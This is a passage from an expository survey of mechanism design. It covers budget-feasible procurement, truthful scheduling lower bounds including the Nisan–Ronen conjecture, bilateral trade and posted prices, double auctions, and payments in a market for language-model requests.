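| Submodular, may fall | Deterministic | 18.93 | 2.41 |

All these figures are for a buyer who can collect every report before deciding. If sellers instead arrive one at a time in random order and the buyer must make each a final offer, the best ratio Charalampopoulos and colleagues proved for monotone submodular values is 1,046.

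Subadditive values are more general still, requiring only that two groups together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design* (2012) proved that some mechanism achieves a constant approximation ratio for them, but did not construct one.

The main step analyzes a game in which the buyer splits its budget into prices, one for each seller, and an opponent splits the same sum into costs. The buyer gets every item whose price is at least its cost. If the buyer draws its prices independently from the same distribution as the opponent's costs, the expected value of the items it gets equals the expected value of the items whose cost is at least their price. Every item is in at least one of these groups, so the buyer expects at least half the total value. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single distribution over prices then guarantees at least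 half the value in expectation against any costs that fit the budget. Because the prices do not depend on the costs sellers report, no seller gains by lying.

Computing that lottery takes exponential time. *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) gives a fast alternative mechanism. It needs a routine that finds the best bundle at given prices, and its approximation ratio grows only as $O(\log\log n)$ in the number of sellers $n$.

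### Sellers the buyer cannot do without

If items are worthless separately, no truthful mechanism that stays within the budget can guarantee any share of the best result. Suppose the buyer has a budget of 12 and needs three links, each with a cost of 1, and every other route costs too much. If any one owner reported 10 instead, the path would still cost only 12, so a mechanism that guarantees any share of the best result must buy it. Each owner's threshold is therefore at least 10, and the buyer would have to pay at least 30 when all three report 1, exceeding the budget. Singer proved that the same impossibility holds whenever the buyer needs a complete team of two or more.

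A similar problem arises when one seller has several items, even if values are additive. Suppose the only seller has one item worth 1 and another worth 100, and the budget is 12. The first item might cost 12 and the second might cost more than the budget, so a mechanism with any guarantee on the buyer's value has to offer 12 for the first item alone. The seller's own report cannot change that price. If the first item actually costs nothing and the second costs 12, the seller sells the first for 12 and the buyer misses the item worth 100.

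Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025), in *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, proved that with $n$ items, not even a lottery can have a ratio below $n$ for such sellers. They therefore changed the benchmark to the most value the buyer could afford with known costs, counted after removing whichever seller contributes most. In the example this benchmark is zero, so any mechanism meets it. Against this benchmark they obtain constant ratios for additive and submodular values, and a ratio that grows with the logarithm of the number of sellers for subadditive values. When no seller contributes more than a small share of the value, the new benchmark is close to the old one. When one seller dominates, both the guarantee and the buyer's position are weak.

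### Buyers who care what they spend

So far the buyer has placed no value on unspent money, so it would prefer an item worth 10 that costs 9 to one worth 8 that costs 1, even though the first creates a surplus of 1 and the second a surplus of 7. Eden and colleagues study a buyer who wants to maximize welfare, which is the value of the items bought minus their true costs. For additive values, they give a DSIC and ex-post IR mechanism that always stays within the budget and achieves at least $1/(2+\sqrt2)$, or about 29%, of the best possible welfare. The mechanism does not require prior information about the costs.

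For submodular values, Cui and colleagues give a falling-price auction that also ensures the buyer never pays more than the items are worth. If adding a seller never lowers the value, then apart from a small error, welfare is at least 0.0877 times the value of the best set, minus the full cost of that set. If the best set is worth 10 and costs 1, this guarantees only that welfare is at least about −0.12. The bound is positive only when the best set is worth more than about 11 times its cost.

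Eden and colleagues show that no such guarantee exists for the buyer's own utility, the value of the items minus the payments, even with a single seller. Suppose the seller's item is worth 1 to the buyer and its cost $c$ can be any amount below 1. If the buyer knew $c$, it could pay $c$ and keep $1-c$. To guarantee itself a fixed share of that for every $c$, it would have to offer a price between $c$ and 1 with at least some fixed probability. No lottery over prices can do this, because the probability of a price between $c$ and 1 goes to zero as $c$ approaches 1.

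If the buyer knows the distributions of the sellers' costs, a simple mechanism lets it keep, on average, at least one fifth of what the best DSIC and ex-post IR mechanism within the budget could give it. That best mechanism gives the buyer less than it could get if it knew each seller's cost. To build the simple mechanism, Eden and colleagues first let the budget hold only on average, which makes the problem solvable with virtual costs. They then turn the solution into fixed take-it-or-leave-it prices that keep spending within the budget, and separately handle sellers whose prices would use up a large part of it.

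### When the requirements hold only on average

Some buyers may accept weaker guarantees for sellers. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) do not ask sellers to report their costs. Each seller decides whether to take part, and the buyer divides the budget in proportion to what each participant adds to the total value. With a budget of 12 and four items of equal value that cost 2, 3, 5 and 6, the two sellers with the lowest costs take part and receive 6 each. A third participant would reduce the payment to 4, which is less than either remaining seller's cost. If every cost is small relative to the budget, the buyer gets at least about half the value it could get with known costs in any outcome where no seller wants to change its decision.

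Sellers now have to guess who else will join. If the second seller's cost is 4.5, either that seller or the one with cost 5 may join, depending on who commits first. If both join, both lose money.

*Budget-Constrained Procurement* (Belloni, Lopomo and colleagues, 2018) studies a buyer who wants up to a fixed quantity of one good from suppliers whose private unit costs are drawn from the same known distribution. If the budget would cover the full quantity even at the highest possible cost, the buyer should run the second-lowest-price auction. If it would not cover the full quantity even at the lowest possible cost, the buyer should spend the whole budget on the cheapest supplier, at a unit price equal to the second-lowest reported cost. Both mechanisms are DSIC and ex-post IR, and weakening these requirements would not help the buyer.

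Between these extremes, weakening the two conditions does help. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires honesty to be a supplier's best choice only on average over the other suppliers' costs, and interim IR requires only that an honest supplier not lose money on that average. For example, suppose a buyer with a budget of 1.5 wants one unit, and each of two suppliers has a unit cost of 1 or 2 with equal probability. The buyer could use the following rules.

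| Costs | Who does the work | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Half each | 0.75 each |
| 1 and 2 | The cheaper supplier | 1.25 to the cheaper, 0.25 to the other |
| 2 and 2 | Half each | 0.75 each |

The buyer always gets a full unit for 1.5. A supplier with cost 2 expects to be paid 0.5 and to bear a cost of 0.5, so it breaks even on average. A supplier with cost 1 makes a profit of 0.25 and would make the same by claiming a cost of 2. But when both costs are 2, each supplier bears a cost of 1 and is paid 0.75, so it loses 0.25 and ex-post IR fails. The payment of 0.25 to a losing supplier in other cases offsets this loss on average.

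A buyer who requires ex-post IR can get at most three quarters of a unit when both costs are 2. If a full unit is worth 4 to the buyer, the best DSIC and ex-post IR mechanism leaves it with 2.44 on average, compared with 2.5 under the rules in the table.

Belloni and colleagues found the same pattern for continuous distributions. Over most of the intermediate range, the best mechanism under the weaker requirements must sometimes pay a supplier other than the cheapest, and it cannot meet the ex-post requirements. For two suppliers with costs uniform between 1 and 2, a budget of 1.67 is enough under the weaker requirements to always buy one unit from the cheaper supplier, while the buyer would need 2 under DSIC and ex-post IR.

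They also found the best DSIC and ex-post IR mechanism for two suppliers, and it runs as a falling-price auction. With the same costs, a budget of 1.5 and a unit worth 10 to the buyer, their formula gives two critical prices, 1.62 and 1.40:

- If a supplier leaves above 1.62, the other receives the whole budget and supplies what it buys at that price.
- If both leave between 1.62 and 1.40, they split the budget and supply 0.46 units each.
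- If one leaves in that range and the other stays until 1.40, the one that stays supplies the full unit for 1.5.
- If both are still active at 1.40, the price keeps falling until one leaves, and the other supplies the full unit at that price.

A low-cost supplier accepts a lower price per unit to avoid having to share the budget. If the suppliers' costs are 1.2 and 1.6, the buyer gets a full unit for 1.5. Without the sharing rule, the cheaper supplier would have supplied only 0.94 units for the same 1.5. Belloni and colleagues left open which DSIC and ex-post IR mechanism is best for three or more suppliers.

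## Finishing tasks as early as possible

A buyer who rents machines from several owners may care more about when all the work is done than about its total cost. Suppose $n$ machines have different owners, and machine $i$ needs time $t_{ij}$ for task $j$. Only the owner knows these times, and a machine can be quick at one task and slow at another. An owner's cost is the total time its machine spends working. The buyer wants to minimise the finishing time, which is when the last machine stops. Nisan and Ronen posed this problem in 1999 to find out how much a buyer loses by insisting on truthful reports.

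### A separate auction for each task

One mechanism holds a separate auction for each task. Each machine's owner reports how long the machine would take to do each task. The machine with the lowest reported time gets the task, and its owner receives a payment equal to the second-lowest reported time.

An owner's profit is the sum of its profits from the separate auctions, and its report for one task does not affect the other auctions. Each auction is DSIC and ex-post IR, so the whole mechanism is too. It is also the VCG mechanism, because giving every task to its fastest machine minimises the total time worked.

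With $n$ machines, the auctions produce a schedule that takes at most $n$ times as long as the best possible one. If the best schedule finishes at time $T$, each machine works for at most $T$, so the total time worked is at most $nT$. The auctions minimise the total time worked, so their total is also at most $nT$, and no machine finishes later than that.

That worst case can nearly occur. In an example with ten machines and ten tasks, the first machine needs 1 unit of time for each task, and every other machine needs 1.01. The first machine wins all ten auctions and finishes at time 10, while giving each machine one task would finish them all by time 1.01. As the gap between the machines shrinks, the ratio of these finishing times approaches 10, and with $n$ machines and $n$ tasks it approaches $n$.

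### The Nisan–Ronen conjecture

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic DSIC mechanism can guarantee an approximation ratio better than $n$, but they proved only a lower bound of 2. Their argument uses weak monotonicity. If an owner reports lower times for the tasks its machine has and higher times for all the others, the machine must keep exactly the same tasks, because the total time for that set has fallen relative to every other set.

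Two machines and three tasks are enough to prove the bound of 2. Suppose every task takes 1 on either machine, and machine A gets two tasks while machine B gets one. If B's time for its task falls almost to zero and its times for the other two rise slightly, B still gets only that task, and A finishes at 2. The best schedule would move one of A's tasks to B and finish at just over 1. Now suppose A gets all three tasks. If A's time for one of them falls almost to zero and its times for the other two fall slightly, A keeps all three and finishes at nearly 2, but giving B one of the other two would finish at 1.

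Other researchers slowly raised the lower bound from 2, reaching 2.41 and 2.61 in 2007, then 2.75 and 3 in 2020. None of these bounds grew with the number of machines, $n$. A bound of $1+\sqrt{n-1}$ followed in 2021, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the full bound of $n$ in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. This bound holds however much computing time the buyer has, so no deterministic DSIC mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee than the separate auctions.

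The proof looks for a star, in which one machine, the root, shares one task with each of the other $n-1$ machines, the leaves. All other machines would take far too long over these tasks. Each leaf needs time $z$ for its task. For each task, the root has a threshold, the highest time it can report and still get the task while its other times are zero. Christodoulou and colleagues show that some star has two properties, up to a small error:

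1. The root's thresholds add up to at least $(n-1)z$.
2. The root gets all the tasks even when all its times are just below their thresholds at once.

The root then works for about $(n-1)z$, although the leaves could have finished everything by time $z$. Adding a task of length $z$ that only the root can do raises the root's finishing time to about $nz$, while the best finishing time is still $z$.

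In the simplest case of the first property, thresholds are proportional to the rival's time. If machine $i$ beats machine $j$ whenever its time is below $a$ times $j$'s, then $j$ beats $i$ whenever its time is below $1/a$ times $i$'s. Since $a + 1/a$ is at least 2, the thresholds of all machines against all others sum to at least $n(n-1)z$, so at least one machine's thresholds sum to at least $(n-1)z$.

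The second property can fail because a mechanism may price tasks as a bundle. Suppose an owner can earn 0.5 for doing either of two tasks alone and 1.5 for doing both. If one task takes no time, the owner will also do the other if it takes less than 1, so each task's threshold is 1. But if both tasks take 0.9, the owner does neither. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore give each pair of machines many parallel tasks. They prove that with enough parallel tasks, the buyer can pick one per leaf so that the second property holds.

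### What a lottery can gain

The best lotteries start from a rule for tasks that machines can divide among themselves. Each machine gets a share of a task in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is its time for the task. This is the proportional sharing rule from the section on one private cost, with $\alpha = 2$. If $x_i$ is machine $i$'s share and $s$ is any other machine, then

$$x_i t_i \;\le\; \frac{t_i\,t_s^2}{t_i^2+t_s^2} \;\le\; \frac{t_s}{2}.$$

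In the best schedule, the tasks done by any machine $s$ other than $i$ take $s$ at most $T$ in total, so under the sharing rule they occupy machine $i$ for at most $T/2$. The tasks that machine $i$ does in the best schedule occupy it for at most $T$. Machine $i$ is therefore busy for at most $T + (n-1)T/2 = \frac{n+1}{2}\,T$.

If tasks are indivisible, the buyer can assign each one at random, using the shares as probabilities. Each machine's average working time then stays within that bound, but in any one draw some machine may work far longer than its average. In 2008, Lu and Yu limited this effect with a truthful-in-expectation mechanism that has an approximation ratio of $(n+5)/2$.

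*Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, September 2026) presents a lottery that is truthful in every draw. For each task, it excludes any machine whose reported time $t$ is more than twice the lowest. For each remaining machine, it draws a random number $E$ from an exponential distribution, and it gives the task to the machine with the smallest $E\,t^2$. Each remaining machine's chance of getting the task is therefore proportional to $1/t^2$. Once the numbers are drawn, an owner can't lose a task by reporting a shorter time, so threshold payments make every draw DSIC and ex-post IR.

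With $n$ machines, the average finishing time is at most $\frac{n+1}{2} + 2\sqrt{n\ln n} + 2$ times the best. This bound is $n/2 + o(n)$, so its excess over $n/2$ becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. For 1,000 machines the bound is 669, compared with 1,000 for separate auctions. The bound is below $n$ only when there are at least 80 machines.

### Why a lottery cannot gain more

For many years the best lower bound for lotteries was $2 - 1/n$, which left open the possibility that some lottery always came within a constant factor of the best schedule. The September paper ruled this out for lotteries over a discrete list of DSIC mechanisms by applying the star argument to random inputs, which gave a lower bound of about $0.086(n-1)$. In November, three papers raised the bound to $(n+1)/2$ and proved it for every mechanism that is truthful in expectation.

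All three use the fact that the average finishing time is at least the average working time of any one machine. A machine's average working time depends only on its chance of getting each task. Suppose the buyer has a single task, which takes 1 on either of two machines and far too long on the rest. The two machines' chances of getting it add up to one. Over all pairs of machines, the chances add up to $n(n-1)/2$, so some machine's chances against the others add up to at least $(n-1)/2$. Now let this machine be the root of a star, sharing one such task with each other machine, and add a task of length 1 that only the root can do. If the root's chances are the same when all the tasks are present, it works for $1 + (n-1)/2$ on average, while the best schedule finishes at 1.

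This would complete the proof if the mechanism assigned each task independently. But the assignment of one task may depend on the reports for another, and the mechanism could give all the shared tasks to the leaves when the whole star is present. The hard part is to show that truthfulness prevents this for some inputs.

Anastasiadis and colleagues, in their November paper, do so in three steps, which they developed and checked with the help of AI models, principally ChatGPT 6:

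1. They add many tasks that some machine can do in no time, and average the mechanism over the number of such tasks. This changes neither the best finishing time nor the truthfulness of the mechanism. In the limit, changing the times of one such task has no effect on the others, as long as some machine can still do it in no time.
2. They take two tasks shared by the same two machines. Under a truthful mechanism, a machine's share of a task is the rate at which its profit falls as its time for the task rises, and the two machines' shares add up to one. Combined with the first step, these equations imply that an owner's loss from a longer time on one task does not depend on its time for the other.
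3. They put $\ell$ parallel tasks between every two machines and pick one per leaf. The root keeps at least a fraction $(1-1/\ell)^{n-2}$ of what it would get if the mechanism handled each task alone. With ten machines and $\ell = 100$, this is 92%, and it approaches 100% as $\ell$ grows.

In *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, whose proofs GPT-6 Astra assisted with, Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measure how a machine's share of a task changes when other tasks are present, separating the effect of each group of tasks from the effects of its smaller subgroups. For a group of at least $n$ tasks, where $n$ is the number of machines, truthfulness gives one linear equation per task and one unknown per machine. There are at least as many equations as unknowns, and the only solution is zero. Any truthful mechanism with a guarantee can therefore be replaced by one with almost the same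 guarantee and no joint effects among $n$ or more tasks.

Wang and colleagues then replace each task in the star with a group of $L$ small tasks of length $1/L$, and include each small task with probability $\rho$. When $\rho$ is tiny, usually at most one task is present and nothing distinguishes the root from the leaf, so the root's average working time is about $\frac{n+1}{2}\rho$. Even for very small $\rho$, a large enough $L$ leaves many tasks in each group, which brings the best finishing time close to $\rho$. Without joint effects among $n$ or more tasks, the root's average working time is a polynomial in $\rho$ of degree at most $n-1$ that stays between 0 and $n\rho$. This polynomial can't bend quickly, so it is still near $\frac{n+1}{2}\rho$ when the best finishing time is already near $\rho$.

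*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) reaches the same bound by constructing a limiting mechanism in which a machine's chance of getting a task depends only on the times for that task. Li also improves on Lu and Yu's mechanism by correlating the assignments of different tasks. Roughly, the improved mechanism sorts the tasks a machine might get from longest to shortest, groups them so that the probabilities in each group add up to one, and gives the machine at most one task per group, which keeps its working time near its average. For seven or more machines, the ratio is exactly $(n+1)/2$, so the bound is tight.

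| Machines | Best deterministic DSIC ratio | Ratio reached, truthful in expectation | Proven lower bound, truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.506 | 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.28 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.63 | 3.5 |
| 7 or more | $n$ | $(n+1)/2$ | $(n+1)/2$ |

### Machines that differ only in speed

The loss disappears if each machine has a single speed for all tasks and the sizes of the tasks are public. Each owner's only private number is then the machine's cost $b$ per unit of work, which is 1 divided by its speed. Archer and Tardos proved that some mechanism meeting both requirements always achieves the earliest possible finishing time.

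The buyer picks a schedule with the earliest finishing time $T$, breaking ties in a fixed order that ignores the reports. Suppose a machine with $w$ units of work raises its report from $b$ to $b'$. If the chosen schedule still finishes at $T$, the buyer chooses it again, because the higher report can't make any other schedule faster. Otherwise, the schedule now finishes at $b'w$. Any schedule that gave this machine more than $w$ units would finish later, so the buyer won't choose one. A machine's workload therefore never increases when it raises its report. A sufficiently slow machine gets no work, so the area payment is finite.

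In the earlier example with tasks of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1 and a second machine of speed 1, the greedy method gave the first machine more work when it slowed down. Exact optimisation instead cuts its work from 2.2 to 2 when its speed falls from 1.1 to 0.9, because it gets the large task in place of the two small ones.

Finding the best schedule can take too long when there are many tasks. Archer and Tardos give a fast randomized mechanism that first fills the machines in order of speed, splitting tasks if necessary. It then assigns each split task to one machine at random, with each machine's chance equal to its share of the task. No machine works for more than three times the best finishing time. The payments exceed the machines' costs by at most a logarithmic factor, unless one machine has most of the processing power. In 2010, Christodoulou and Kovács found a fast deterministic mechanism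 that comes within any chosen percentage of the best finishing time.

Minimising the sum of finishing times weighted by urgency still conflicts with truthful reports, as the section on one private cost explained. Archer and Tardos proved that no DSIC mechanism for this goal has a ratio below $2/\sqrt3$, about 1.15. Suppose one job has weight 1 and a very slightly larger one has weight 0.366. With machine speeds of 1 and 0.732, the best schedule puts the larger job on the slower machine and has a weighted sum of 1.5. If that machine speeds up to 1.366, the best schedule gives it the smaller job. A DSIC mechanism can't give a machine less work when it speeds up, so it must choose a worse schedule at one of the two speeds. The next-best schedule at 0.732 has a weighted sum of 1.732, which is 15% more.

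### The role of each requirement

When machines have a different private time for each task, DSIC causes the entire loss. Weak monotonicity restricts only the allocation, and the proofs for lotteries use only inequalities that compare an owner's profit under different reports. A fee that does not depend on the owner's report cancels out of these inequalities. The lower bounds would therefore hold even if the buyer could charge owners so much that they all lost money. Such fees can eliminate the buyer's bill in a path auction, but they can't improve the schedule here.

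Adding ex-post IR does not worsen the best ratios any further, because the mechanisms that reach them already satisfy it. Separate auctions never pay a winner less than its reported time, and Li's mechanism covers each owner's reported cost in every draw. The sharing rule for divisible tasks has a finite area payment because $\alpha > 1$.

A buyer who knows more about the machines can get closer to the best finishing time. If each time can take only one of two public values, a deterministic mechanism by Lavi and Swamy always finishes within twice the best time, though no deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees a ratio below 1.1 in this case. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan use predictions of the times. Their mechanism's ratio is bounded by a constant when the predictions are accurate and grows at most in proportion to $n$ when the predictions are wrong. Nisan and Ronen reached the exact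 optimum by assuming that the buyer can watch the machines work and set the payments afterwards.

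## Trade between buyers and sellers without a subsidy

So far only the agents doing the work have had private information, and the buyer has paid their information rents. In a market, buyers also have private information about what the good is worth to them. A third party who neither makes nor uses the good then has to run the mechanism, so both sides' rents must come from the gains from trade or from an outside subsidy.

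Suppose a seller can supply a good at a cost of 6 and a buyer values it at 10. Under VCG, the buyer would get the good with any report above 6, so it pays 6. The seller would make the sale with any report below 10, so it receives 10. Each gains 4, but the trade creates only 4 in total, so the organiser has to cover a deficit of 4. For a single buyer and seller, the VCG deficit always equals the whole gain from trade.

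A fee of 2 per trader would close this gap, but it would violate ex-post IR, as the entry fee in the first section did. A buyer with a value of 6.5 would lose 1.5.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Weaker requirements do not remove the deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller and one buyer of an indivisible good. They assumed that:

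- each trader knows its own valuation, and the two valuations are independent;
- each valuation has a positive density throughout an interval, and the two intervals overlap;
- both traders are risk neutral.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism without outside money can ensure that the good changes hands exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. This holds even if the mechanism only has to meet the weaker requirements of Bayesian incentive compatibility and interim IR. (The next section covers goods whose value to one trader depends on what the other knows.)

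The proof uses virtual costs and virtual values. Let the cost $c$ and the value $v$ both be uniform between 0 and 1. Averaged over all trades, the organiser has to pay the seller at least the virtual cost, $2c$, and can collect at most the buyer's virtual value, $v - (1-F(v))/f(v) = 2v - 1$. To break even, it needs $2v - 1 - 2c$ to average at least zero, so the value has to exceed the cost by at least 1/2 on average. If the pair trades whenever value exceeds cost, the average difference is only 1/3.

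The organiser then loses 1/3 per trade, and a trade takes place half the time, so the smallest possible subsidy averages 1/6. This equals both the expected gain from trade and the average VCG deficit. For these distributions, relaxing DSIC and ex-post IR therefore does not reduce the average subsidy needed for efficient trade.

Efficient trade without a subsidy can be possible when the assumption about densities fails. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. This is no longer possible if the cost and value have positive density, however small, throughout the intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3]. *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* gives the exact conditions under which DSIC, ex-post IR and efficient trade are compatible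 when there are finitely many possible valuations.

### Why only a fixed price is left

*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) shows that, for one buyer and one seller, essentially the only mechanisms that meet both requirements without the organiser gaining or losing money are posted prices. The organiser announces a price in advance, and the pair trades if both accept it.

Suppose a mechanism used two different prices. A seller with cost 6 and a buyer with value 10 trade at 8, while a seller with cost 9 and a buyer with value 12 trade at 10. If the seller with cost 6 meets the buyer with value 12, they also trade, because a buyer cannot lose the trade by reporting a higher value. The price is again 8, because otherwise a buyer with value 10 or 12 would gain by reporting the other value. So the buyer with value 12 pays 8 if the seller reports 6 and 10 if the seller reports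 9. The payments balance, so the seller receives whatever the buyer pays, and the seller with cost 6 gains by reporting 9.

The same steps apply to any two trades, so every trade must take place at the same price, whatever the traders report. If a pair doesn't trade, the organiser can't charge either of them without violating ex-post IR, so it can't pay either of them and still balance its budget.

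In *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) removed some technical conditions that Hagerty and Rogerson needed. They also covered lotteries, and proved that each one is equivalent to drawing a price at random from a fixed distribution. For example, a mechanism could let the pair trade with probability $v - c$ at a price halfway between their reports. A price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls between $c$ and $v$ with the same probability, and when it does, its average is the same halfway point. For deterministic mechanisms, Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) extended the result to traders who bargain over several goods in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*.

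The table compares five rules for a cost and a value that are both uniform between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Chance of trade | Expected gain from trade | Organiser's average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 50% | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| Trade if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Random price between 0 and 1 | 17% | 0.083 | 0 |
| Organiser's most profitable rule | 12.5% | 0.083 | +0.042 |

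The best fixed price loses half of the worthwhile trades but only a quarter of the gain, because most of the lost trades are worth little. The second rule is the best possible without a subsidy under Myerson and Satterthwaite's weaker requirements. The traders can achieve it by each naming a price and splitting the difference, but each must then shade its price based on its beliefs about the other.

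The expected gain is 1/8 with the fixed price and 9/64 under the second rule, so the fixed price yields only a ninth less than the weaker requirements allow. Čopič and Ponsatí put this loss at more than half, but they compared 1/8 with 9/32, which is the probability of trade under the second rule.

A fixed price also does fairly well for other distributions. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any price between the two medians keeps at least half of the possible gain, so the organiser needs to know only roughly where the medians are. If the value and the cost are exponentially distributed with the same average, the best fixed price keeps about 74% of the possible gain. The share lost tends to be largest when sellers usually have high costs, which is also when there is little to gain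 from trade.

Hagerty and Rogerson's result requires the budget to balance exactly. If the organiser may keep money, other mechanisms also meet both requirements. In the last row of the table, the organiser offers the seller $v - 1/2$ and asks the buyer for $c + 1/2$, and the pair trades if both accept. This rule restricts trade so that the organiser makes a profit. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a mechanism that runs a surplus and yields a larger expected gain than any posted price.

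### McAfee's double auction

With several buyers and sellers, the organiser can take its prices from traders who don't trade. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, designed a mechanism that does this, for traders who each want to buy or sell one unit:

1. The organiser sorts buyers from the highest value to the lowest and sellers from the lowest cost to the highest, and pairs them in that order. Let $k$ be the number of pairs in which the value is at least the cost.
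2. It averages the value of buyer $k+1$ and the cost of seller $k+1$. If this average lies between the cost of seller $k$ and the value of buyer $k$, all $k$ pairs trade at that price.
3. Otherwise, or if there is no such buyer or seller, it drops pair $k$. The remaining buyers each pay the value of buyer $k$, and the remaining sellers each receive the cost of seller $k$.

Suppose the buyers' values are 10, 8 and 2, and the sellers' costs are 3, 7 and 8. Two pairs can gain from trade, 10 with 3 and 8 with 7. The average of the third buyer's value and the third seller's cost is 5, which is not between the second pair's cost of 7 and value of 8, so the organiser drops the second pair. The first buyer pays 8, the first seller receives 7, and the organiser keeps 1. The total gain from trade is 7, compared with 8 if both pairs traded. Under VCG, both pairs would trade, each buyer would pay 7,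 each seller would receive 8, and the organiser would lose 2.

If the third buyer's value were 7 instead of 2, the average would be 7.5. Both pairs would then trade at 7.5, with no loss and a balanced budget.

In the first case, the buyer with value 8 cannot gain by lying, because to trade it would have to report more than 10 and pay 10. The seller with cost 7 would likewise have to report less than 3, and would receive only 3. The first buyer cannot lower its price of 8, because it drops out of the trade if it reports less than 8.

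The mechanism gives up at most the least valuable of the $k$ worthwhile trades, so it loses at most $1/k$ of the possible gain. This bound holds for any values and costs, but the typical loss in a large market is much smaller because the value and cost in the last worthwhile trade are usually close. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the total gain averages about 25, of which the last trade contributes about 0.015. With one buyer and one seller, however, the mechanism drops the only trade, so a posted price is better.

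The organiser's surplus can be large even if almost no trade is lost. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, describe markets in which the organiser takes nearly all the gain from trade, and warn that traders might move to another market. Suppose nine buyers value the good at 100 and one values it at 99, while nine sellers have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1. Nine pairs trade and create a gain of 900. Each of those buyers pays 99 and each seller receives 1, so the organiser keeps 882 and the 18 traders share 18.

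Their own mechanism uses one price for everyone, the lower of buyer $k$'s value and seller $k+1$'s cost. In the example with three buyers and three sellers, both numbers are 8, so both pairs trade at 8. If the third seller's cost were 9, the price would still be 8, but the second buyer would drop out, leaving one buyer for two willing sellers. The organiser would then choose the seller by lottery, because if it always chose the cheaper one, the seller with cost 7 would claim a lower cost to get the sale. The lottery picks the seller with cost 7 half the time, so the expected gain is 5, compared with 7 under McAfee's rule. On average, the mechanism still achieves at least $1 - 1/k$ of the possible gain, all of which goes to the traders.

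*A dominant strategy double clock auction with estimation-based tâtonnement* (Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2021) describes an auction with two moving prices in which traders can buy or sell several units. The auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible and ex-post individually rational, and it never runs a deficit. Under some conditions on the valuations, it becomes efficient as the market grows.

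### The smallest subsidy for efficient trade

An organiser with outside money may prefer to keep every worthwhile trade while spending as little as possible. The shortest-path method in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* also works when buyers have private values, provided the organiser has a finite list of each trader's possible valuations.

Suppose the seller's cost is 6 or 9 and the buyer's value is 10 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. The table shows what the buyer pays, what the seller receives, and the organiser's balance. The middle column shows the VCG-type payments that cost the organiser least.

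| Cost and value | Ordinary VCG | Cheapest VCG type | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 | 6, 10 (−4) | 7, 9 (−2) | 7, 9 (−2) |
| 9 and 10 | 9, 10 (−1) | 9, 9 (0) | 10, 9 (+1) |
| 6 and 7 | 6, 7 (−1) | 7, 7 (0) | 7, 6 (+1) |
| 9 and 7 | No trade (0) | No trade (0) | No trade (0) |
| Average balance | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the seller's cost is 6, the buyer trades at either value, so it must pay the same price at both, and ex-post IR limits that price to 7. When the seller's cost is 9, only a buyer with value 10 trades. The organiser can charge it the full 10, because claiming a value of 7 would mean no trade, which is no better for the buyer. The organiser has to put in 2 when the cost is 6 and the value is 10, but it recovers this in the other cases.

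In random tests with 16 agents, the method needed a smaller subsidy than the cheapest VCG variant in 88.3% of cases. If several allocations are equally efficient, the subsidy can also depend on which one the organiser chooses.

### Truthfulness on one side only

If the organiser knows the seller's cost, it doesn't need a subsidy. It can charge the buyer that cost and pass the money to the seller, so the two trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the cost. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this for a market in which clients send requests to language models run by different companies.

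IEMAS estimates the quality, delay and cost of serving each request with each model, accounting for text the model has already processed. It then assigns requests to providers to maximize total value minus total cost. Each client pays the cost of its own request plus the amount by which its presence lowers the gain available to the other clients.

Suppose a provider can handle one request at a cost of 6, and two clients value the service at 10 and 9. The first client is served and pays 9, which is the provider's cost of 6 plus the gain of 3 that serving the second client would have created. The provider receives 6, leaving 3. Clients only use up capacity and never increase the gain available to others, so their payments always cover the costs. The paper proves that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for clients.

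The proof doesn't cover providers. The paper assumes their reported costs are honest because the system calculates them from the amount of text processed and the price per unit. The system can check the amount of text, but a provider's price per unit need not equal its true cost per unit. If the provider above claimed a cost of 8 instead of 6, it would still get the job, receive 8 and make a profit of 2. STAR, the mechanism for linked tasks, instead treats providers' costs as private and pays them information rents.

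IEMAS could also give providers VCG payments, and the paper mentions symmetric payments as an option. The provider in the example would then receive 10 while the client still paid 9, so the organiser would lose 1.

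## What weaker versions of the two requirements allow

Relaxing DSIC and ex-post IR did not reduce the average subsidy needed for efficient trade between one buyer and one seller with uniform valuations, but it did help a buyer with a fixed budget. Whether the weaker versions are worth using depends mainly on how the agents' private information is related and how much the buyer trusts its beliefs about it.

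### The weaker versions defined

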